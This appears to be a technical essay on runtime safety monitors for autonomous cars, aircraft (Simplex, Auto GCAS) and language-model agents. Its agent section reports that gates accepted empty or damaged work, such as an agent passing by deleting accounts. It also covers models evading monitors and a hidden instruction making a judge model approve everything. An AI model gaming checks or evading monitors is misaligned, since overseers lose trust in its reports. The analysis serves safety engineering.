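The safety claims needed for cars are more modest than those for airliners, and testing can support them. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that 275 million miles without a fatality would give 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does better. Five thousand cars driving 55,000 miles each would cover that distance in a year.

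The evidence applies only to the software the cars were running, which developers change often. Matching the safety of human drivers may also not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a target of at most one death per billion miles, which would take about three billion miles to demonstrate, and they think the public may demand a rate ten or a hundred times lower.

Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that finding and fixing failures will make the dangerous ones much rarer. In an example they borrow from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, each fault in the first system has appeared about ten times, so the developers have found practically all of them. In the second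 system they have found about 1 per cent. Repairing these faults makes the first system almost free of serious failures, but the second still fails 99 per cent as often as before.

Nobody knows in advance which kind of system a given neural network is. Bloomfield and Rushby think difficult driving situations are more like the second. They doubt that any test set would have included a case like the San Francisco accident in which a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi.

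### Checking against the wrong picture of the world

A self-driving car needs a description of the road, vehicles and people around it at that moment, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a local model. It also needs a domain model, which describes how such things behave, including how quickly a car can brake. The perception software builds the local model, and the action software uses both models to choose what to do.

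A monitor can check the chosen action with conventional code. It takes the proposed speed and steering, calculates where the car will be, and compares this with the positions of everything in the local model. Engineers can prove that this code is correct. But if a pedestrian is missing from the local model, even correct code can approve a path that hits them.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore divide monitored systems into two classes. A system is "assuredly guarded" if its monitor uses no machine learning for perception or action, as with the drone, and "unassuredly guarded" if its monitor depends on machine learning, typically for perception. Only an assuredly guarded system can support the very strong claims that Littlewood and Rushby derive from a probably fault-free monitor.

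In the earlier formulas, failures of shared perception count toward M1, the rate of missed alarms from parts that the monitor and the operational system have in common. Suppose a car's action software makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours, and its perception misses a person in its path once in 10,000 hours. A perfect monitor that uses the same perception eliminates the dangerous choices, which cuts the rate of dangerous events elevenfold, from 1.1 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. Further work on the monitor's code cannot lower the remaining rate, which comes entirely from the shared perception.

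### The Uber collision of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had cameras, radars and a lidar, and its software combined their results by giving some sensors priority over others. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the software classified her.

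| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A monitor that relied on the software's predictions would have found no collision to prevent for most of those six seconds. The domain model was also wrong, because the system's design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians (investigation quoted in Fortune, 2019) and Herzberg was not at a crosswalk.

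This is strong evidence against a monitor that shares the operational system's perception, but weaker evidence against a simple independent one. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes findings that radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the system tracked her until the crash. A check for any solid object ahead would not have needed to classify her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

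Volvo had fitted the car with such a check, automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", as Fortune (2018) reports. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's software also delayed any planned emergency braking by one second in case the alarm was false. According to the preliminary findings, the software recognised the need to brake 1.3 seconds before impact. The delay used up most of that time, and the human operator was looking away from the road.

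People who would rather improve perception can also cite this case. Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers wrote that software knowing about this crash, so its success here is little evidence that it would handle the next unusual case.

### What simple emergency braking misses

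Emergency braking needs little more than a radar and some equations for how a car slows down, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. American rules will require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that emergency braking is enough for a self-driving car, mainly because it covers so few hazards. They cite a government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections.

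The emergency system's response is also crude. If the primary system plans to steer gently around an obstacle and the emergency system brakes hard first, the vehicle behind may hit the car. The primary system then has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the emergency brakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing argument. There may be countless ways to get into danger, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A monitor therefore only has to recognise when one of these responses is needed, not every kind of accident. This is a good argument against counting accident categories, but the monitor still has to detect the truck approaching from the side.

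### Monitors that use machine learning

A learned monitor can cover more hazards, but its developers have to show that its perception is accurate. Much research has studied robustness, the property that a small change in an image does not change the classification. Formal methods can prove robustness for fairly simple networks, but not yet for the object detector of a self-driving car, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Even a proof of robustness would not show that the perception is accurate, because a network that consistently classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle can still be robust.

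The perception software could also report how uncertain it is. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want it to output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and to state the conditions under which its results are reliable. They cite conformal methods, which derive error bounds from measured performance. In a simple version, developers compare 1,000 distance estimates with the true distances and sort the errors by size. If the 951st smallest error is 0.8 metres, the next estimate will be within 0.8 metres of the true distance with at least 95 per cent probability. A monitor can then allow that much extra room around every object.

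The bound holds only if the new scene comes from the same mix of conditions as the 1,000 measurements. Like testing, the method is also limited by the number of measurements. With *n* measurements, the smallest chance of error it can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so guaranteeing a chance of one in a billion requires about a billion measurements.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs address the assumption about conditions. Such a detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers often report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar test inputs. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, which might look good in a benchmark, a car that processes ten images a second would have 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring several high scores in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms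 but delay real ones.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor indicator of error. A parade float is unfamiliar but harmless, and the software in Tempe failed to consistently classify a woman with a bicycle, which is a familiar sight. A detector's measured performance also depends on which unfamiliar inputs its developers thought to include in the test.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to look for surprises over time. In their design, the car uses its local model to predict what its sensors will report next. Small errors lead to small corrections, and a large error triggers a slower, more deliberate process. If a vehicle the car has been following vanishes, that process might infer that something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds, is hiding it, and the car could change lanes as a precaution. They think this design justifies only modest confidence, but even conventional code could count inconsistencies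 like the changing classifications in Tempe.

### Restricting where the system operates

Developers can sometimes change the task so that a conventional monitor is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. Winther and Fredriksen propose laying a cable in the road for the car's sensors to follow, which the car could do with only a few lines of code. It would avoid collisions by applying simple rules to lidar or radar data.

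Winther and Fredriksen argue that these conventional functions would keep the AI from being safety-critical. If the AI behaved badly, it would trigger the functions more often, which they treat as a reliability problem. Developers could let it keep learning in service, since the safety argument assumes nothing about the AI. This is an advantage over testing, where every change to the software weakens the earlier evidence.

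Their proposal for collisions is less convincing because it uses a lidar with simple rules, which Jackson and colleagues found could not be both tolerant and sensitive. It would work on the shuttle's track, where any obstacle is a reason to stop, but on a public road in winter it would have to cope with snow.

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest dividing driving into narrower conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". They call these micro-ODDs, after the "operational design domain" for which developers approve a system. Each condition would have its own conventional monitor. In heavy traffic, the monitor might use radar and emergency braking, while on a highway it could use a camera to look farther ahead and slow the car earlier. Another component would detect the current condition and select the monitor. It would probably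 use machine learning, but telling a highway from a city street is much easier than finding every pedestrian.

### Layers of different monitors

Nuclear plants often have a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown. It tries to bring the plant back within limits without shutting it down, so the shutdown system is needed less often. Bloomfield and Rushby would put a learned safety system in a similar position in a car, between the primary and emergency systems. Suppose the primary system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and brake hard. The learned safety system, which also treats the object as possibly dangerous, could have changed lanes earlier.

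Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Unassured |
| With a monitor that uses the same local model | Unassured |
| With a monitor that has separate learned perception and its own local model | Unassured |
| With different perception systems that build one shared local model, and a monitor that uses it | Weakly assured |
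| The same, with a conventional emergency monitor | Assured, with fewer emergency interventions |

With the conventional monitor added, engineers have to support only a modest claim about the learned layer. If the car would otherwise brake hard once in 100 hours, a learned middle layer that handles 99 per cent of these cases reduces that to once in 10,000 hours. Engineers can test that claim with several hundred cases.

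But this reasoning works only for hazards that the emergency monitor covers. If a truck approaches from the side and the emergency monitor has only a forward-looking radar, the middle layer is the last defence rather than a way to reduce demands on an assured backup, and a success rate of 99 per cent is far too low. For hazards the emergency monitor misses, Bloomfield and Rushby's architecture depends on learned components, as their opponents say it must.

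Two learned layers may also fail together, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Making the complex system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose a monitor that does no perception of its own. The operational system has to send it a certificate, a package of evidence that the next action is safe. As with Sha's sorting program, checking the evidence can be simple even when finding it takes sophisticated software.

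In the main example, a car's controller proposes to continue ahead in falling snow. It removes the lidar points that look like snowflakes and selects points that show a clear lane. The certificate contains the proposed action, the selected points and the distances needed to interpret them. The lidar unit signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose among readings but cannot invent any.

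Each lidar point is physical evidence, because the laser pulse must have travelled to that point without hitting anything on the way. The monitor checks that

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top;
- the gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

If the lane is three metres wide and the largest permitted gap is 10 centimetres, each row needs at least 29 points. Any object wider than 10 centimetres must block at least one of them. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, the certificate has too large a gap, and the monitor rejects it.

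Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks. They also proved that an object wider than the largest gap must cover a point in a row, and used a solver to confirm this for rows of up to about 100 points. Their step from one row to a whole surface is less careful. They let points lie slightly above or below their row's nominal height, and conclude that the monitor detects any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than the row spacing plus this tolerance. With rows 10 centimetres apart and a tolerance of 2, it should detect any such obstacle over 12 centimetres tall. But the points in one row may be 2 centimetres too high and those in the row below 2 centimetres too low, which leaves a 14-centimetre gap that a 13-centimetre obstacle could fit through. Counting the tolerance twice fixes the bound, but the mistake shows that two proofs can be correct while the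 reasoning that connects them is wrong.

They tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, using confetti as snow. With suitable filter settings, the monitor accepted certificates for a clear lane. When they changed the controller to also filter out plastic cables, which stood in for branches, the monitor rejected the certificates. The lidar readings in these experiments were unsigned, but in a separate timing test, signing and verifying 100 points took only 1.4 milliseconds.

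The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the controller functions that produce the certificate have 2,162. Most of the difference comes from two general-purpose libraries. The code written specifically to generate certificates has 98 lines, about three times as many as the monitor. But verifying the controller would require verifying the libraries too, and a real car's perception software would be far larger.

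Certificates based on camera images are weaker because a pixel doesn't directly show where anything is. Jackson and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from a car running openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several errors. It also rejected proposed lines when waiting cars hid the lane markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a real car.

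Another version combined the camera with lidar to reject lines that were not on the ground, after incidents in which Tesla cars appeared to treat a bright reflection on a barrier as a lane line. The monitor correctly rejected a raised strip of tape that resembled a lane line in the camera image. But the controller supplied the ground's position to the monitor without proof, so the safety argument still depended on the controller's complex ground-detection software.

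For the lidar example, Certified Control answers much of the case for trusting learned components. The monitor would not need to classify Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle, only to detect that something was blocking the lane. But it couldn't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and it might miss a tall, very thin object. The certificate shows that the lane is clear now, which is little help if a person is about to step into it. To cover that case, the controller would have to certify a prediction about human behaviour, and no sensor reading is physical evidence for such a prediction.

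### Language-model systems

Many language model outputs are easier to check than to produce. A compiler, a set of tests or a proof checker can examine a program that a model writes. Conventional software can often check a schedule or an engineering design against its constraints, or simulate the result. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which a model translates informal requirements into a formal language, a verification tool looks for a counterexample, and the model uses the counterexample to try again. If an output passes a sound check, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it.

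Many other outputs have no such test. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which can be worded identically whether it comes from someone writing in a second language or from a plagiarist. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they conclude that where AI provides most of a system's functions, "it is likely that checking involves more AI".

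| Output or concern | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Program code | Compiler, tests, proof checker |
| Plan, schedule or design | Constraint checker or simulator |
| Bias in a decision about a person | Repeat the request with only race or gender changed, and compare the answers |
| Whether a summary is fair or advice is suitable | Another model or a human reviewer |

Advocates of training can cite how well models handle the last kind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test that cast ChatGPT as a robot assistant watching a woman with shopping bags reach for a small child's hand near a car park. It explained why the robot should offer to carry some bags rather than take the child's hand. Nobody knows how to write that judgement as a predicate over sensor readings. Bloomfield and Rushby find such training "rather effective", though they compare it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

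They object that a safeguard inside the model relies on the same understanding of the situation as the answer it checks. They also argue that language models should be expected to fail often, because they have no explicit model of the world and produce text by statistical association. This second argument is hard to reconcile with Claude's machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries. But the objection to internal safeguards doesn't depend on it, because even a capable model can misjudge a situation both in its answer and in its review of that answer.

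Monitors could also read a model's internal activity instead of its output. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some models can also evade their monitors.

Even where conventional code can check an output, the check may be worse than it looks. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies software that lets an AI agent attempt a task repeatedly. Many such systems count the task as finished when the agent reports that it is. The system in the paper instead requires approval from a "gate", a separate monitor that the agent cannot modify, and limits the number of attempts.

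One study tested gates, the checks that accept or reject an agent's work, by damaging finished work and seeing whether the gates still accepted it. In a catalogue of 69 tasks, it found 47 gates that accepted work when the thing to be checked was missing. One checked that every transaction in a set of accounts had a category and that debits equalled credits. Both conditions are true of an empty file, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for law reports on a known list, so it never examined fake citations to other reports.

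After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. When the team damaged the work in new ways, the unchanged gates accepted 23.3 per cent. The earlier score of zero mostly showed that the repairs had dealt with that particular set of tests. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If an agent produces defective work four times, and each attempt independently has a 23.3 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.767⁴, or about 65 per cent.

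Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to add a model as a second judge without weakening a conventional gate. The system accepts the work only if both approve it. For defective work,

P(gate and judge both accept) ≤ P(gate accepts).

The inequality holds however unreliable the judge is, even if a hidden instruction in the work causes it to approve everything. A bad judge can only cause more false alarms. But if there is no useful conventional gate, as when checking whether a summary is fair, the right-hand side is close to 1 and the system depends almost entirely on the judge.

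*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes a more ambitious arrangement, in which proof checkers run alongside teams of AI agents. Each component would propose changes to its state, and a supervising component would allow a change only if the components concerned agreed and their joint rules still held. Gopinath used the proof checker Lean to verify that local guarantees of this kind combine into a guarantee for the whole hierarchy. The network of checkers is still a proposal, and someone would have to prove that the running software and its effects on the outside world match the mathematical model.

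Gopinath also requires the specification to say what the system must be able to do. If *L*min is the set of required behaviours and *L*max the set of permitted ones, the system's behaviours *L* must satisfy

*L*min ⊆ *L* ⊆ *L*max.

Without the left-hand condition, a system that refuses every task would pass, as would the drone that only hovers over its launch pad. The proofs cover only the properties people have written down, so handling the shopping bags and the child's hand correctly still depends on the model's training.

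## Whether a monitor can act in time, and what a false alarm costs

An alarm makes a system safer only if a safe response is still available. Sceptics doubt that one usually is, because there may be no safe response, the alarm may come too late, or the response may do harm. The software in Uber's test car did not determine that braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before the collision. On Flight 903, a monitor blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to regain control.

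Advocates answer that engineers should design the alarm and the response together, so that the alarm comes early enough for the response to work. The standard way to do this is Sha's Simplex architecture.

### How Simplex chooses the moment

The Simplex architecture consists of an unverified controller, a verified backup controller and verified decision logic, which includes the monitor. The unverified controller performs the main task and can be a neural network or a human pilot. The backup performs a simpler one, such as bringing a car to a stop.

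The decision logic has to distinguish a state that is safe now from one that can stay safe. A state is recoverable if the backup could take over at that point and keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is not recoverable because it can't stop in time.

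Simplex repeats a short cycle:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The decision logic calculates where that command would take the system by the next cycle.
3. If the resulting state is recoverable, the decision logic passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command instead.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, it always stays in one. The decision logic accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a recoverable state. The backup's command also leads to one, because otherwise the backup could not keep the system safe indefinitely. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a rule under which every state the system can reach before the next decision must be safe, and every state it can reach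 when that decision is made must be recoverable.

The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm at the edge of the recoverable set, because by the time the system is about to become unsafe, the backup can no longer help.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car needs 0.3 seconds to detect an obstacle and switch to the backup, which then brakes at 6 m/s². At speed *v*, the car travels 0.3*v* before the brakes act and *v*²/(2 × 6) while they do. Its state is recoverable if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

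*d* ≥ 0.3*v* + *v*²/12.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Latest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 8.3 m | 11.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 33.3 m | 39.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 9 m | 75 m | 84 m |

For a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) to stop in time, the monitor must raise the alarm at least 39.3 metres before the obstacle. If its designers had set this distance to 10 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at almost 19 m/s, even if they had proved the monitor's code correct.

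The 39.3 metres is a minimum because it assumes the car holds its speed until the brakes act. If the unverified controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds, the alarm would have to come at 42.5 metres. The figure also assumes a dry road. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 72.7 metres to stop, and an alarm at 39.3 metres leads to a collision at 14 m/s. The set of recoverable states depends on the backup and the conditions, so a monitor designed for one set of brakes may be wrong for another.

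### How sensor error creates false alarms

Now suppose the measured distance can be wrong by 2 metres and the measured speed by 1 m/s, in either direction. A monitor that ignores these errors may raise the alarm when the obstacle is only 33.8 metres away, in which case the car will hit it at about 8 m/s.

To rule this out, the monitor has to assume that the obstacle is 2 metres nearer than measured and the car 1 m/s faster. The alarm then always comes at least 39.3 metres from the obstacle. But it comes at about 45 metres when the readings are accurate, and at 50.9 when they make the obstacle seem too near and the car too fast. A controller that would start braking at 43 metres would stop safely by itself, but the monitor will often override it first. These false alarms occur even if the code has no bugs. Changing the margin only exchanges false alarms for missed ones, while a better sensor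 reduces both.

Designers can also make a false alarm less disruptive with a gentler response. Switching abruptly between two controllers can wear out machinery and throw passengers about, and the system may flip back and forth at the boundary. To limit this, some designs keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate condition for switching back. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the unverified controller's command only as much as safety requires.

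In a simple example, the strongest braking and the strongest acceleration are both 1, in suitable units. One possible filter limits the acceleration *u* of an approaching vehicle to

*u* ≤ (2*d* − *v*²)/(2*v*) − 1.

At a speed of 1, the vehicle needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. When it is 2.5 away, the limit on its acceleration is 1, so the filter changes nothing. At a distance of 1.5 the limit is 0, so the vehicle may hold its speed but not increase it. At a distance of 0.5 the limit is −1, so it must brake fully. The vehicle slows gradually, but the filter starts to interfere earlier than a switch would.

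### Checking the backup's plan at runtime

Simplex requires developers to prove in advance that the backup works. This proof is manageable for a car braking in a straight line but very hard for a group of aircraft that must avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces most of the proof with a check at runtime.

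In this design, the unverified controller proposes one command, and an unverified backup planner extends it into a complete plan that ends in a state the system can safely stay in, such as a drone on the ground. The decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe throughout, stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on, so a bad planner can make it less useful but not less safe. This holds as long as the system starts with a checked plan, the decision module is correct and the simulation model is accurate.

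Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and cross to the opposite side. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 units of each other. The team deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a run with seven robots, the planner proposed crossing paths at the eleventh step. The decision module rejected the plan and used the stored one, which kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans. Every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

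The check has a gap. After a plan's last command, the robots coast in straight lines, and the decision module accepts the plan if those lines don't cross. Suppose one robot is creeping east at a speed of 0.1, while another starts 5 units farther north and heads south at a speed of 2, along a line half a unit west of the first robot's starting point. Their lines never cross, but the robots come within 0.75 units of each other. Calculating the closest approach, as Copilot's well-clear monitor does, would catch this. The gap probably made little difference in the simulations, where the backup sends the robots outward, but the safety theorem assumes a decision module without such gaps.

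The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner relied on neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu bases its turn advice on pairs of aircraft, but the team applied it to larger groups. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

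| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex interfered less because it overrode the aircraft's intended paths only when the required 1,500-foot separation was at risk. With seven aircraft, the team could lower the required separation to 1,000 or 500 feet by changing one number, without retraining the networks.

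These results show that the switching logic can work with a faulty planner, but not how it would perform on real aircraft, because the decision module made its predictions with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft. A gust of wind would move a real aircraft by more than the half-foot margin. The team added sensor errors and disturbances to the check for seven robots, which then took about 2 milliseconds, but did not add them to the check for aircraft.

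Simulation speed also limits how far ahead the system can check. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in those two seconds, while the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre. Each aircraft would need its own processor, or the decision module would often run out of time and fall back on old plans.

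### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A monitor with a single, fixed response needs far less computation. The US Air Force has used one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. It monitors a human pilot, whose behavior also cannot be verified.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The unconscious student could not respond to the recorded voice warning or the instructor's three radio calls. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

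Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer, and starts the recovery when the two meet. That point is the edge of the recoverable set for one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Because the manoeuvre is short and always the same, the predicted path is unlikely to differ much from the actual one.

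Pilots would not accept a system that took over during deliberate low flying, so the designers had to find out how long it should wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and set the limit at 1.5 seconds. A recovery that begins with less time left is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The 1.5 seconds must cover the combined errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds was equivalent to more than 1,350 feet of altitude.

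Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit might otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the buffers for low flying or turn the system off.

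Every such exception prevents some false alarms but also causes the monitor to miss some real dangers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, just as the Air Force began installing Auto GCAS. One had lost his bearings on a landing approach, a phase when the rule about landings might keep the system from acting.

The designers were so strict about false alarms because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. A more sensitive version that could prevent all of them would prevent only about 90 per cent if one pilot in ten turned it off. Hobbs and colleagues point out that elevator doors call for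 the opposite choice, tolerating false alarms, because a person the system misses can be hurt, while a false alarm at worst means someone has to take the stairs.

### Saves and nuisance activations

The published counts of saves differ slightly, mostly because they come from different dates.

| Source | Saves |
|---|---|
| Air Combat Command, for May 2016 | 4 |
| AFRL, with the latest save in July 2020 | 10 aircraft, 11 pilots |
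| AFRL's undated page on the system | 11 aircraft, 12 pilots |
| Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, undated, from the manufacturer | 12 F-16s, 13 pilots |

According to a US Navy press release cited in The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025), the technology had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s as of 2022.

The number of saves is plausible, though nobody can rerun these flights without the system to check. According to AFRL, F-16 losses from mid-air collisions average one a year, or 24 per cent of all losses, and ground collisions cause roughly half of all losses, which would be about two a year. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), also written for AFRL, attributes only 26 per cent of aircraft losses to ground collisions, or about one a year. The Air Force could therefore have expected to lose between 9 and 17 F-16s to ground collisions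 over the eight years to 2022. The comparison is rough because not every F-16 had the system, but it doesn't suggest that the Air Force is counting many recoveries that pilots would have managed themselves. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 models that first received it.

There is much less evidence on false alarms. None of these accounts gives the number of unnecessary recoveries in service, although the designers considered that number decisive. The evidence from testing is better. The Defense Post reports that one squadron flew 16 missions over desert and mountains to look for false warnings and recoveries in the Navy's related system for older F/A-18s.

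More air forces are adopting the technology. According to Aviation Week, the Navy will install it on two newer types, the Super Hornet and the Growler. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported in December 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install it on Israeli F-16s.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A backup is easiest to design when the system has a safe resting state. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop. If the monitor acts too early, the operator loses only electricity or time, so the designers can set wide margins. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its backup has to keep it flying.

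| System | Where the backup takes it | What it still needs there |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Shutdown | Cooling |
| Train | A standstill | Protection from following trains |
| Small drone | The ground | Nobody underneath |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | A circle at a safe height | Fuel, a working engine and empty airspace |
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | A path clear of the ground | A pilot who can take over again |

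The difference is one of degree, since even a shut-down reactor produces heat. But the responses in the last two rows only delay the danger. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, so it may have to act again if the pilot is still unconscious.

A resting state also helps only if the system can reach it. Phan and colleagues study a rover that must never run out of power. Its backup plan is to return to the last charging station, and its navigation backup guarantees that the return uses no more energy than the outward trip. So if the rover set out fully charged, it has to turn back before it has used half its battery. The unverified navigation software offers no such guarantee, so when the mission planner switches to its backup, the navigation component has to switch too. Otherwise the rover may take a longer route and run out of power before reaching the station.

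Monitors' responses can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at once. If each monitor has its own response, the aircraft can deal with the more urgent danger first, but pulling up may carry it across the boundary. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this greatly increases cost and development time. It also loses some of the simplicity that made each monitor easy to verify.

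### Finding out whether a monitor helps

For a particular system, the dispute comes down to quantities that engineers can estimate. Let *F* be the rate of dangerous situations, *a* the share of them in which the alarm comes while the state is still recoverable, and *b* the share of those in which the response works. Let *N* be the rate of false alarms, *c*₁ the harm done by an accident and *c*₂ the average harm done by a false alarm. The monitor reduces total harm if

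*F* × *a* × *b* × *c*₁ > *N* × *c*₂.

Suppose a car gets into a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, the alarm comes in time in 80 per cent of cases, and braking then prevents the accident in 90 per cent of those. If one false alarm in a thousand causes an equally bad accident, such as a collision from behind, the monitor does more good than harm as long as it raises fewer than about one false alarm every 14 hours. Drivers would turn it off at a much lower rate of false alarms, so *c*₂ also has to include the protection lost when people stop using the monitor.

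Engineers can estimate *a* by replaying recordings of accidents and near misses, with realistic delays and sensor errors, and checking whether each alarm comes early enough. They can estimate *N* by running the monitor on ordinary trips with its response disconnected.

Testers have to trigger the response on purpose to measure *b*. Air Combat Command reports that AFRL's tests of Auto GCAS produced 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If real emergencies resembled the tests, this would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one recovery in 500 fails, but that resemblance is hard to achieve. A Navy programme manager, quoted in Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*, expected testing to be expensive: "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

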